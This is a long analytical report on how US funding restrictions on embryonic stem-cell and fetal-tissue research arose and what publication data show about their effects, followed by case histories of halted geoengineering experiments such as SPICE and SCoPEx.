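On 9 March 2009 President Obama revoked Bush's limit by executive order. Two days later he signed a budget that contained the Dickey-Wicker rider, so the government could pay for research on new stem-cell lines but still could not pay to derive them. The NIH invited comments on draft rules and received tens of thousands. It set aside those that opposed all embryonic stem-cell research, because the president had already decided to fund it.

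Opponents then went to court. In *Sherley v. Sebelius*, they argued that the rider covered the whole chain of work, from the destruction of the embryo to the experiments on its cells. The plaintiffs included a Christian medical association and an embryo adoption agency, but judges let only James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, continue. An appeals court held that they could sue because they now faced more competition for grants. The moral objection behind the case did not give any of the plaintiffs the right to sue.

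On 23 August 2010 federal judge Royce Lamberth agreed with their reading of the rider and ordered the government to stop funding. The NIH halted its own experiments and froze new grants. An appeals court suspended the order 17 days later, and in April 2011 it ruled two to one that the rider was ambiguous and the NIH's reading reasonable. Lamberth then had to rule for the government, and the appeals court upheld his decision in 2012. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2013.

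The injunction achieved what years of lobbying had not, without an election or a vote in Congress. It depended on a few words in a spending bill, written before anyone had derived a human embryonic stem cell.

### Fetal tissue

Research on fetal tissue is a separate field, but most of the same organisations oppose it. Scientists obtain the tissue after an abortion, often to study development or to give laboratory mice a human immune system. They do not cause the abortion, and supporters say the tissue would otherwise go to waste. Opponents answer that researchers who use it benefit from a killing and help make abortion respectable. The Washington Stand, a news site published by the Family Research Council, accepts research on the body of someone who chose to donate it, but likens using tissue from abortions to selling the organs of a murdered person.

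The Reagan administration suspended federal funding for fetal tissue transplants in March 1988. Clinton lifted the suspension within days of taking office in 1993, and Congress then wrote the funding into law, with rules on consent and a ban on selling tissue. The dispute resumed in 2015, when anti-abortion activists released secretly filmed videos of Planned Parenthood staff discussing payments for fetal tissue. Planned Parenthood said it charged only for its costs.

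In June 2019 the first Trump administration stopped government scientists from using tissue from elective abortions. University researchers could still apply for grants, but Yeager's *NIH Announces Details of Human Fetal Tissue Research Restrictions* reported that they would have to explain why no other tissue would do. A new ethics board would then review their proposals. Paige Comstock Cunningham, a former president of the campaign group Americans United for Life, chaired the board, and Prentice was a member. The board met in 2020 and advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed, according to *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

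For those few months, members of the movement came close to being gatekeepers themselves, because their recommendation would normally decide whether a grant was funded. In April 2021 the Biden administration reversed the limits and announced that it would not convene another board.

### The decisions of 2026

The second Trump administration went further. On 22 January 2026 the NIH (2026) stopped funding research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories and elsewhere. It had supported 77 such projects in the 2024 financial year. According to Ropes & Gray, scientists with existing grants could move the money to other work within the same project and could still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths. Researchers say that such tissue is often unsuitable.

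The announcement came the day before the March for Life, the anti-abortion movement's annual demonstration in Washington. On the day of the march, the NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), extended the limit to everything it funds. It also published a page of praise titled *WTAS* (2026), short for "what they are saying". Kristan Hawkins, the president of Students for Life, had posted the news from the White House. Senator James Lankford wrote that he had called for the change "for years".

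That same day the NIH paused approval of new lines for its register of embryonic stem cell lines that its grants may be used to study, while it reviewed whether other methods could replace embryonic stem cells (NIH, 2026). The 503 lines already on the register remained available, including more than 200 with mutations linked to disease. The agency had approved its last new line in December 2023 and was receiving fewer applications, so the pause itself probably stopped little work. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and its allies overstated its effect when they described it as "effectively ending the registry". The review mattered more because it could lead to a limit on the existing lines, which Ropes & Gray point out would affect many more scientists than the fetal-tissue decision.

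The NIH asked for comments by 24 April. A week before the deadline, Summers told supporters of the American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, that a pause was "not enough" and urged them to submit comments (*NIH Must Permanently End Taxpayer-Funded Destruction of Human Embryos*).

The four Catholic organisations asked the NIH to stop funding the research and the president to revoke or replace Obama's order. They claimed that adult and induced stem cells were plainly superior. But they grouped these two very different kinds of cell together, and so counted the long record of bone-marrow transplants in favour of the much newer induced cells. Their evidence that embryonic cells had cured almost nobody included a news report about a man whose type 1 diabetes may have been cured by a treatment made from embryonic stem cells.

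Louttit (2026), in *Public Comment*, made a more careful case for the Lozier Institute. He observed that trials of embryonic cells were tapering off while trials of induced cells were growing, and quoted Yamanaka's account of looking at an embryo and thinking of his daughters. He also predicted that scientists would answer the NIH with lists of experiments that needed embryonic cells, and argued that such lists were irrelevant because the public may set moral limits on useful research. He adopted the standard of the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, who wants the products of science to be "ethically acceptable to everybody". Taken literally, that standard would let any group with a sincere objection veto research.

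Scientists responded much as Louttit had predicted. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) called embryonic cells the "gold standard" against which researchers check induced ones. It said that limits could derail late-stage trials for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy. A federation of biology societies also asked the NIH to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). The two sides were partly answering different questions. If induced cells need embryonic ones as a benchmark, they are not yet a full replacement, but someone who thinks the embryo was a person will not find that a sufficient reason to use embryonic cells.

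The NIH has since closed the comment period, but it does not appear to have announced a decision.

The fetal-tissue limit also spread to the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War. On 20 October the department barred research with tissue from elective abortions in all the work it conducts or supports, including animal experiments. The directive took effect at once and expires on 20 October 2028, according to *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on the anti-abortion news site LifeNews. Its definition of elective abortion excludes cases where the pregnancy endangered the woman's life or resulted from rape or incest.

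### What one president can give, the next can take away

Congress usually gives the NIH money for broad purposes and lets the agency decide which research to support. The president appoints the agency's leaders and can therefore attach conditions to the funding without a vote in Congress. If Congress passes a bill to remove a condition, the president can veto it and needs the support of just over a third of one chamber to sustain the veto. In 2006 majorities in both houses voted to change Bush's policy, but he vetoed the bill and the policy lasted nearly three more years.

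This suited a movement that made up a large part of one party's electorate but couldn't win a majority for its position in the country or the Senate. It only needed to help elect a president and then get his attention. But his successor could undo his orders with new ones, and Democratic presidents had supporters among scientists and patients who expected them to do so.

| Restriction | Who imposed it | How long it lasted |
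|---|---|---|
| Suspension of funding for fetal-tissue transplants | Reagan administration | March 1988 to January 1993 |
| Dickey-Wicker rider | Congress | Since January 1996 |
| Funding for existing stem-cell lines only | President Bush | August 2001 to March 2009 |
| Injunction in *Sherley v. Sebelius* | A federal judge | 17 days in 2010 |
| First limits on fetal tissue | First Trump administration | June 2019 to April 2021 |
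| End of NIH funding for tissue from elective abortions | Second Trump administration | Since January 2026 |
| Pause on new stem-cell lines | Second Trump administration | Since January 2026 |
| Defence department directive | Second Trump administration | October 2026, due to expire in October 2028 |

The rider has outlasted every executive restriction because opponents have to win a vote to remove it. Five presidents, from both parties, have signed budgets that contain it. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has introduced a bill to apply the new fetal-tissue standard across the federal government, which would give the standard similar protection. The bill is unlikely to pass soon, since Democrats won the November 2026 midterms and will lead Congress from January.

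Even the Dickey-Wicker rider could now be at risk. *Dozens of Pro-Life Groups Urge Trump to Veto Any Democrat Pro-Abortion Bills* (Ertelt, 2026) describes a letter asking the president to reject any spending bill that omits the Hyde amendment, which bars most federal funding of abortion, or "similar pro-life riders". Ertelt does not mention Dickey-Wicker by name. The groups want the veto to protect these riders as it protected Bush's policy, but this time a veto could lead to a government shutdown.

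Some of a policy's effects last after it is reversed. A scientist choosing a field for the next ten years has to consider who might win the next two elections, and may avoid embryonic cells even while the government is funding work on them. The publication record gives some idea of how much research the limits prevented.

### Whether the campaign caused these decisions

The documents show that the bishops and their allies demanded an end to funding, that presidents met with them, and that officials timed an announcement for their march. It is harder to show that a president would have acted differently without the campaign.

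Bush may simply have agreed with the groups. His memoir, *Decision Points*, devotes a chapter to stem cells and presents the policy as the result of his own moral reasoning, though a former president has good reason to prefer that account to one in which supporters pressured him. The groups could still have influenced the policy by helping to elect a man who agreed with them, but then twenty years of organising over abortion would deserve more of the credit than the campaign on embryo research.

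Some decisions went partly against the campaign. Bush funded research on existing lines after the pope had asked him not to fund the research. In his first term, Trump restricted fetal tissue research but left embryonic stem cells alone, although anti-abortion legislators urged him to act. Both presidents seem to have given the movement something while avoiding the step that would have angered the most patients and scientists. In 2026, too, the administration made a firm decision on 77 projects and left the larger field to a review. Two headlines collected by HHS suggest that abortion opponents were asking for more at the time and that one newspaper saw the announcements as an "olive branch". On that reading, the groups did have influence, and the administration responded with the concession that was politically easiest to make.

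Officials gave different reasons to different audiences, so their statements do not settle the question. HHS said the fetal-tissue limit would "uphold the sanctity of human life" and modernise science. The NIH (2026) justified its stem-cell review almost entirely by the promise of newer methods. Bhattacharya gave both moral and scientific reasons for the fetal-tissue decision, and said he found the use of the tissue "morally abhorrent".

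The scientific reason also depends partly on the campaign's earlier success. The NIH argued that its support for fetal-tissue research had been falling since 2019 and that better models had appeared. But in 2019 the first Trump administration told applicants to justify using the tissue and sent their proposals to a board that rejected nearly all of them. Some of the decline may be due to better alternatives and some to scientists who stopped applying, and official papers alone don't show how much each contributed.

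## What publication data show about the stem-cell funding limits

When President Bush limited federal money to existing stem-cell lines in August 2001, many American scientists predicted that their country would fall behind. Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, made the first attempt to check this by counting published papers. The Daily Princetonian's *U.S. lags in stem cell work, study finds* (2005) reported that he found the American share of new publications unexpectedly low and declining. Later estimates range from a loss of more than half the expected output, at the worst point, to no loss. They differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, covered different years and used different comparisons.

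### The 2001 policy as a natural experiment

A simple count of papers can't isolate the limit's effect, because other countries were investing more in science around 2001 and the American share might have fallen anyway. Furman and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison with research on RNA interference, a method of switching off chosen genes. The policy didn't restrict that research. Both RNA interference and human embryonic stem cell research grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998, and they excited biologists about equally. Few laboratories worked on both, so scientists were unlikely to move from one to the other when the funding changed.

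Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. A few years after the policy, foreign scientists publish 200 in each field, while Americans publish 180 on RNA interference but only 90 on stem cells. The RNA interference figures suggest that, without the policy, American stem-cell output would have fallen to 90 per cent of foreign output. It fell to 45 per cent, so the estimated effect of the policy is to cut American stem-cell output to half of what it would have been.

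Bush's policy suits this method because it applied to one field and its details surprised nearly everyone. It was still an imperfect experiment. The administration had already put grant applications on hold while it reviewed the subject, so scientists had reason to worry before August. The NIH had also never funded research on these cells, so the policy brought the first federal grants as well as the limit. The studies therefore measure the effect of getting less support than scientists had expected, rather than the effect of losing existing support.

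### A loss that faded

Furman and colleagues measured stem-cell research indirectly, through citations. They took 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that the NIH had listed as important in June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference from a list compiled by a laboratory supplier. They counted the later papers that cited these each year and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

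They summarise the result as a shortfall of 35 to 40 per cent, although their main table gives an average of 41 per cent for 2002 to 2007. The yearly estimates vary a lot:

| Year | American output below the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002 | 58% |
| 2003 | 60% |
| 2004 | 33% |
| 2005 | 26% |
| 2006 | 34% |
| 2007 | 21% (could be chance) |

The 2001 figure is suspiciously large. The study estimates that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most of the papers that appeared in 2001 must have been under way before Bush announced the limits. It attributes the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but even that leaves little time for an effect to show up in publications. Its model also shows a gap of more than a third in 1999, when Clinton was president and his officials were preparing to fund the research. That estimate is only weakly significant,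 and the gap had nearly closed by 2000, but it suggests that American output could dip for reasons unrelated to Bush.

The size of the loss also depends on which papers are used for comparison. The American shortfall relative to ordinary papers from the same journals was 46 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and about half that afterwards. The shortfall relative to other stem-cell research, which used adult or animal cells, was 36 per cent in those two years and then disappeared.

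Furman and colleagues distrust the comparison with other stem-cell research because scientists could easily switch to it from embryonic cells. But switching should have raised American output in the comparison field and made the gap look larger, and the gap was smaller. The limit may also have discouraged neighbouring stem-cell work, since many laboratories combined the methods. Or American stem-cell research of all kinds may have been growing slowly for some other reason, in which case the comparison with RNA interference makes the policy look more harmful than it was.

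Output at the 25 leading American research universities averaged 33 per cent below the expected level but recovered almost completely soon after 2003. At other American institutions, the average shortfall was 46 per cent and output never fully recovered. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

### Why other researchers found no loss

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American authors accounted for 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of RNA interference papers and slightly more than their share of other stem-cell research (29 per cent over the same years and 31 per cent since 1980). The paper concluded that the funding limit had no significant effect on total American output, though it compared shares and did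 not run a regression.

A German group, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), reached a similar view in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*. They counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells, and found that American groups produced 41.2 per cent of these papers in 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 per cent in 2007 to 2011. They disagreed with *The Race Is On*, by DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, which had reported that American publication was slowing compared with the rest of the world.

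A paper can cite a famous stem-cell paper without reporting any work with stem cells. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched a database and found 1,392 articles, but only 132 of them had used or derived the cells. The rest included reviews and commentary of the kind that citation counts pick up. Levine's *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (2008), which also relied on citations, likewise found the United States lagging. But the inclusion of commentary can't easily explain the loss, because the controversy gave American commentators more reason to write about stem cells after 2001, which should have made a fall in research harder to see.

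Researchers also differ over which country to credit for a joint paper. Owen-Smith and McCormick found a significant gap between American and foreign output after 2002, but they counted international collaborations separately. Of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004 whose journals they could rank, 32 were wholly American, 53 wholly foreign and 23 joint. If the joint papers count as American, the totals are nearly equal, at 55 American and 53 foreign. The choice matters less for Furman and colleagues, who got similar results when they counted a paper as American if any of its authors worked in the United States.

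The choice of years matters more. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's 1998 breakthrough, about 2 per cent of their total. If Americans wrote 14 of those but would have written 28 without the limit, the limit lowered their share for the whole period only from 34.5 to 34 per cent, so even a severe early slump would not show in these figures. Löser and colleagues compared two periods that both fall after the policy began, so they could not have detected a drop in 2001 either. They concede that the limit might have delayed American work in the short term.

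Counting experiments also leaves very few papers from before the policy. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, found that the American share of embryonic stem-cell papers rose from 22 per cent in 1998 to 2001 to 30 per cent in 2002 to 2005, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47 to 39 per cent. This is weak evidence that the limit helped American scientists, because the 22 per cent rests on 14 papers, ten of them with foreign co-authors. Furman and colleagues had 442 American papers from before 2002, though many of these may have been only loosely connected to embryonic stem-cell research.

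Löser and colleagues also object to using RNA interference as a benchmark, because any competent molecular biologist could use it, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, since an easy technique might spread fastest in the country with the most laboratories, or might let other countries catch up sooner.

The most likely explanation for all these findings is that American research slumped for two or three years, probably by less than the 60 per cent in the table, and had largely recovered by 2007. The field was so new that the slump affected few experiments.

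### The loss in deriving new lines

The limit may have had a larger effect on research deriving new stem-cell lines. Moon and Cho divided 993 papers into those about deriving new lines, turning the cells into other tissues, and medical uses. The American share of papers on derivation fell from 25 per cent in 1998 to 2001 to 14 per cent in 2002 to 2005, then rose to 27 per cent in 2006 to 2008. Over the same years, the American share of papers on turning the cells into other tissues increased.

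The counts are tiny. Americans contributed to two derivation papers in the first period and five in the second, when a 25 per cent share would have been nine. Four of those five had a foreign co-author. Vakili and colleagues play down the loss because derivation made up less than a tenth of publications. But derivation was the part of the research that destroyed embryos, so an opponent of embryo destruction might care about it more than about all the rest.

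It is also unclear how the 2001 policy would have caused this loss, because the Dickey-Wicker rider had already barred federal money for deriving lines. The policy may have acted indirectly, by discouraging American scientists from making new lines that they couldn't use in federally funded work.

### Who replaced the federal money

Private donors funded the research before states did. American output began to recover in 2004, but the first state to award grants for research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money roughly matched federal money in the years after the policy. This would explain why the leading universities, which had the richest donors, recovered sooner.

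The private money that replaced federal funding bought less research per dollar, though, because some of it paid for duplicate laboratories and equipment. Scientists who held federal grants had to study newer stem-cell lines in a separate laboratory with its own equipment.

State money arrived later and in larger amounts. Vakili and colleagues put it at $250 million in 2007, while the NIH spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 financial year. Publications climbed steeply from about 2007 in states that began funding in 2005 or 2006, and fell in states that never did. According to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*, 42 per cent of American papers in the field in 2012 and 2013 had a Californian author, compared with 18 per cent of cancer papers. More than half of these Californian papers acknowledged state money, but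 only about 3 per cent of those from Maryland and New York did.

Much of this state money went to research that Bush's policy already allowed. Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2010) reports that Levine examined grants from six states and found that only a small part of the work was clearly ineligible for federal funding. Californians might never have voted for their $3 billion programme if the president had funded the field. Measured in money, leakage may therefore eventually have exceeded 100 per cent, though nobody knows how much the NIH would have spent without the limit.

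Scientists also got by with the old lines better than their protests suggested. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010) reports that 75 per cent of American papers used lines from Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which qualified for federal money. About 75 per cent of British papers and 90 per cent of Canadian ones also used those lines, although both countries had permissive rules. Researchers tended to use lines that others had already studied, so a limit on newer lines hindered them less than it would have if each experiment had needed a fresh one.

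Foreign collaboration is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears. Moon and Cho found foreign co-authors on 41 per cent of American embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 23 per cent of those on RNA interference, and interpreted this as a way around the limit. But the share was 71 per cent before 2002, in a small sample, because Thomson and other pioneers worked with Israeli scientists from the start.

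Vakili and colleagues point out that Americans worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones, versus 1.5 times in the comparison fields. However, scientists in permissive countries also wrote about five times as many papers on embryonic stem cells as those in constrained countries, so Americans would have had more potential partners there anyway. Still, researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to distinguish themselves.

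These data don't show how much the limit slowed the field worldwide. The yearly shortfalls in the table add up to about 2.8 years of American work. If Americans would otherwise have done 40 per cent of the world's research, and nobody abroad replaced any of the lost work, the world lost slightly more than a year of work.

The real figure is probably lower, because comparing Americans with foreigners exaggerates the loss when work moves abroad. If 20 of 100 American papers move to a country that already produces 100, American output falls by a third relative to that country's, but by only a fifth in absolute terms, and world output stays the same. Furman and colleagues estimated worldwide output relative to that of RNA interference research and found no significant change, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of over 40 per cent or a doubling.

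### Countries with tighter rules

Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as "constrained", including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Scientists in these countries wrote only 11 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of those on other stem cells over the same years and 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. American scientists, who faced only a funding limit, had no such shortfall over the decade. In a 2008 comparison of 16 countries, Levine similarly found that those that did unusually well in the field generally had permissive policies.

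The category of restrictive countries is too loose to show that legal bans work and funding limits don't. Vakili and colleagues included countries where "prevailing cultural norms" held the research back as well as those with explicit restrictions. Even the German law let scientists import older lines, and German output grew between 2007 and 2011. Moon and Cho put Japan among the permissive countries. Moving Japan out of the restrictive group does not change the pattern, since the remaining countries wrote about 7 per cent of embryonic stem-cell papers and between 15 and 19 per cent of the others.

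A bigger difficulty is separating the effect of law from that of culture. Where many people object to using embryos, legislators are more likely to restrict the research, and young scientists may be less likely to choose it even if it is legal. Vakili and colleagues gave each country one label for the whole period, so they could not check whether output changed when a law did. The figures show that research was scarce where opposition was strong, but not how much of this the laws caused.

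### Did the limits hasten induced stem cells?

Opponents of embryo research sometimes argue that restrictions helped science by pushing it towards a better method, induced stem cells, which Yamanaka's group first made from mouse cells in 2006. A later medical review, *Application of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells for Disease Modeling*, attributes the search for alternatives to the volatility around embryonic cells. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick suggest more cautiously, in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, that the new method may have developed so fast partly because researchers wanted to work without restrictions.

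The argument is weakest for the invention itself, because Bush's policy did not govern Yamanaka's funding in Japan. According to another review, *Pluripotent stem cell derived hepatocytes*, the successful cloning of mammals inspired his laboratory, since it had shown that an adult cell's nucleus could return to an embryonic state. Yamanaka also recalled thinking about his daughters as he looked at an embryo, which suggests that he had moral reasons too. If so, he shared some of the campaigners' unease, but their victory in Washington did not cause it.

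The development of induced stem cells also depended on research with embryonic ones. The review *iPSCs* describes how Yamanaka's group chose which genes to test from those that biologists had identified by studying embryonic stem cells. Once induced cells existed, laboratories needed embryonic cells to check the results. Löser and colleagues found that 14 of the 16 papers on induced cells in 2008 also used embryonic cells or materials from them, as did 47 of 66 in the first nine months of 2009. A complete ban on embryonic stem-cell research might well have delayed induced cells.

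The limits more plausibly sped up the method's adoption in the United States. Americans wrote about two-thirds of the papers on induced cells in 2008, well above their share of those on embryonic cells, but under half by 2011. We would expect this pattern if the limits had pushed them into the new field and Obama's reversal in 2009 had removed the pressure. But Thomson's group in the United States had helped to invent the human version, and countries that pioneer a method usually begin with a large share of the papers, which shrinks as others catch up. The same thing happened in RNA interference, which nobody had restricted.

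### Firms, treatments and careers

Vakili and colleagues left patents, licensing and drug development to later research, so the best evidence on firms is indirect. Geron, Thomson's original backer, produced 47 of the papers that Furman and colleagues counted after 2001, and only four American universities produced more. Levine suggested that some scientists had moved to companies, where they had less reason to publish. If so, some of the research that America appeared to lose continued in companies but went unpublished.

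American companies also ran the first clinical trials, for spinal cord injuries and two diseases that cause blindness. Geron abandoned its trial in 2011 to save money, more than two years after Obama lifted the limit. Andrews (2024), in *The origins of human pluripotent stem cells*, still described treatments for eye disease and Parkinson's disease as "on the horizon". Because such therapies take decades to develop and can fail for many reasons, it is very hard to isolate the effect of a two- or three-year slump. Owen-Smith and colleagues ask where the treatments would be after a decade of steady federal support, but do not offer an estimate.

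Publication data also omit people who never entered the field because of the political uncertainty. Some researchers who stayed may have stopped citing controversial work to avoid attention, much as Kempner's respondents reworded their grant applications. If so, a fall in citations would partly reflect caution rather than lost research.

Owen-Smith and colleagues interviewed a young scientist who had used Californian money to study nerve cells with a stem-cell line from Harvard. She had published several prominent papers, so she counts as a success in the publication data. After Obama's order, she expected to continue with federal grants. But the embryo donors had consented only to diabetes research, so the NIH would not fund other uses of the line. She told her boss that she would not start again with another line, and she was considering leaving the field.

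## Case histories of halted experiments: geoengineering and high-risk biology

Opponents of embryo research tried to cut off funding for a whole field, whereas campaigners against geoengineering and high-risk biology have more often targeted a single experiment or a narrow class of experiments. They have sometimes stopped these completely, but the decision to stop was nearly always made by someone other than the campaigners, and most of the surrounding research continued.

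| Halted work | Lever | How long | What went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| British balloon test (SPICE) | Public funding | Delayed in September 2011, cancelled in May 2012 | The project's modelling and laboratory work |
| Harvard balloon flight in Sweden (SCoPEx) | Permission for a site | Called off in March 2021, never flown | Harvard's other geoengineering research |
| Sea-salt spraying in Alameda, California | Permission for a site | Since May 2024 | Modelling and laboratory work |
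| Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Agreement among scientists | July 1974 to February 1975 | Other gene splicing |
| Higher-risk gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Permission for a site | July 1976 to February 1977 | Lower-risk work in the city, and work elsewhere |
| Some influenza and coronavirus experiments | Public funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | Exempted projects, and work with other money |
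| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Public funding | Since May 2025 | Privately funded and foreign work |
| Creation of mirror bacteria | Stigma, then public funding | Since December 2024 | Work on mirror-image molecules |

### The SPICE balloon

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth by putting tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them to maintain the cooling.

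*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts the method's possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that. Critics fear that it could damage the ozone layer, disrupt rainfall and give people a new excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and that temperatures could jump suddenly if the spraying stopped. Nearly all of these dangers would come from using the technology rather than from small tests, but campaigners have fought the tests too because they see them as first steps towards use.

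A British project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, planned one of the first such tests. It had £1.6 million in public money from the research councils. Most of the work was on computers and in laboratories, but the team also wanted to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre tether and pump 150 litres of water up a hose to see how the equipment behaved in the wind. A full-size version would be 20 times as tall.

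The main funder required an independent panel to approve the flight before it went ahead. In mid-June 2011 the panel let preparations continue but asked the team to consult more widely, as the project's lead scientist, Matthew Watson (2011), recounts in *DECC response to HOME as reported by geoengineeringpolitics blog*. In mid-September the team announced that it would fly in October.

On 26 September, environmental groups wrote to the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, asking him to suspend the project and cancel the test. ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organisation, promoted the letter, and about 60 organisations signed it. In the *SPICE Opposition Letter* (2011), they accepted that the balloon would spray only water, but objected that its "sole purpose" was to develop hardware for spraying chemicals later. They also thought Britain could not credibly chair international talks on geoengineering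 while paying for such equipment.

Three days later the funder delayed the flight. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported that the decision came after the petition, which is true but implies too large a role for the petition. The next day, Watson wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011), on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the panel had recommended the delay and that his team supported it. He later said that the decision came before the groups' letter arrived. The groups had addressed that letter to the government rather than the funder, and the government turned them down. Geoengineering Politics' *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011), a post by a critic of the campaign, reported that the energy department rejected every argument and replied that such decisions belonged to the research councils.

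ETC Group had also claimed that a United Nations meeting in 2010 adopted a moratorium on geoengineering. Scientific American pointed out that the text never used the word "moratorium". It was a recommendation, and it made an exception for small scientific studies in a controlled setting. The campaigners argued that a kilometre-long hose did not meet that condition.

On 16 May 2012, Watson announced in a blog post, *Testbed news*, that the team had called off the flight. He gave three reasons in his full statement, which the Science Media Centre published in *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. The first was that there were no international rules for geoengineering, so he felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. The second was a patent application. The third was that resolving both problems would take so long that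 the results would come too late to help the project.

Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, had applied for the patent with Peter Davidson, a consultant who advised the workshop where the project began. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, the application covered equipment for carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon or airship. Hunt and Davidson had filed it before anyone proposed SPICE, but most of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Watson called it a potentially significant conflict of interest.

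Watson put governance first when explaining why he cancelled, although Harrison treats the patent as his reason. Hunt said more bluntly that the funder had never approved the flight and the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, also thought the missing approval was reason enough to postpone.

The approval process probably mattered most. Without it, the balloon would have flown in October 2011, before the patent became a problem. The patent then gave the team, which might otherwise have waited, another reason to give up. The letter seems to have had little direct effect, but campaigners may have had an indirect one. ETC Group and its allies had been running the Hands Off Mother Earth (HOME) campaign since 2010, and a funder that expected no opposition would have had less reason to insist on consultation.

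The loss to science was small. Hunt's group tested kites instead of the balloon, and the modelling went ahead. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 study of geoengineering, called the flight an "optional extra".

### Harvard's flight from Kiruna

Campaigners have a much better claim to have stopped SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. Its leaders, the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted to release a small quantity of particles about 20 kilometres up and measure how they behaved.

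Their first flight was planned for June 2021. According to the Keutsch Group, it would have carried no equipment for releasing particles and would only have tested the steering, power and communications of a new balloon platform. The group estimated that other people had flown more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019.

The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation was to launch the balloon from its base near Kiruna, in the far north. Nobody from the project had consulted the Saami, an Indigenous people whose homeland includes Kiruna and some of whom herd reindeer there.

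On 8 February 2021 Greenpeace Sweden, Friends of the Earth Sweden, ETC Group and other environmental groups wrote to three Swedish ministers about the planned SCoPEx test flight (Geoengineering Monitor, *LETTER TO THE SWEDISH GOVERNMENT ON PLANNED SCOPEX TEST FLIGHT*, 2021). That month ETC Group and Tom Goldtooth, who runs the Indigenous Environmental Network in the United States, told the Saami Council about the flight. The council represents Saami organisations in several countries, and its vice-president said it had not previously heard of the project or thought about geoengineering.

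The Saami Council wrote to the project's advisory committee, the space corporation and the government on 24 February 2021, a year earlier than Harrison dates the letter. According to its summary, *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, it wrote jointly with Swedish environmental organisations. They warned of "catastrophic consequences" from the technology and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. The space corporation and Harvard called off the flight at the end of March, about five weeks later.

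*SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, by the student reporters Kahn and Levien (2021), attributed the postponement to the Indigenous group's objections. The timing and the advisory committee's reasoning support this explanation. Harvard had set up this outside committee in 2019, and Keutsch's team had promised not to fly without its approval. The committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden until the public, including Indigenous people, had been consulted. The lack of such consultation was one of the council's main complaints. However, the team had asked for a decision by 15 February and still did not have one when the council wrote, so the flight might have been delayed past the summer anyway.

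It also mattered that the researchers had few other places to launch. They needed a launch company that could handle a 600-kilogram load, and a route over land so they could recover the equipment. They said no American operator could offer this for early summer 2021. The Swedish operator was also state-owned, so it had more reason than most to worry about a dispute with an Indigenous people.

*Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) argues that Indigenous groups have unusual power to make geoengineering research look legitimate or illegitimate. It contrasts SCoPEx with an Australian cloud-brightening experiment near the Great Barrier Reef. The Australian researchers asked the local Manduburra organisation for consent, invited an observer and went ahead. This is only one comparison, and the Australians could offer a more obvious local benefit, since they hoped to protect the reef. But the Saami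 Council's letter achieved within weeks what a similar letter from environmental groups had failed to achieve against SPICE.

Some of the campaigners' other claims are weaker. The council's petition *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* says Indigenous opposition had already driven SCoPEx out of the United States. Goldtooth describes alerting Yaqui leaders to a flight planned near Tucson, Arizona. But the Keutsch Group says an American balloon company cancelled an agreement because the company could no longer obtain launch services. These accounts may concern different flights, but the campaigners have not shown that protest stopped any of them.

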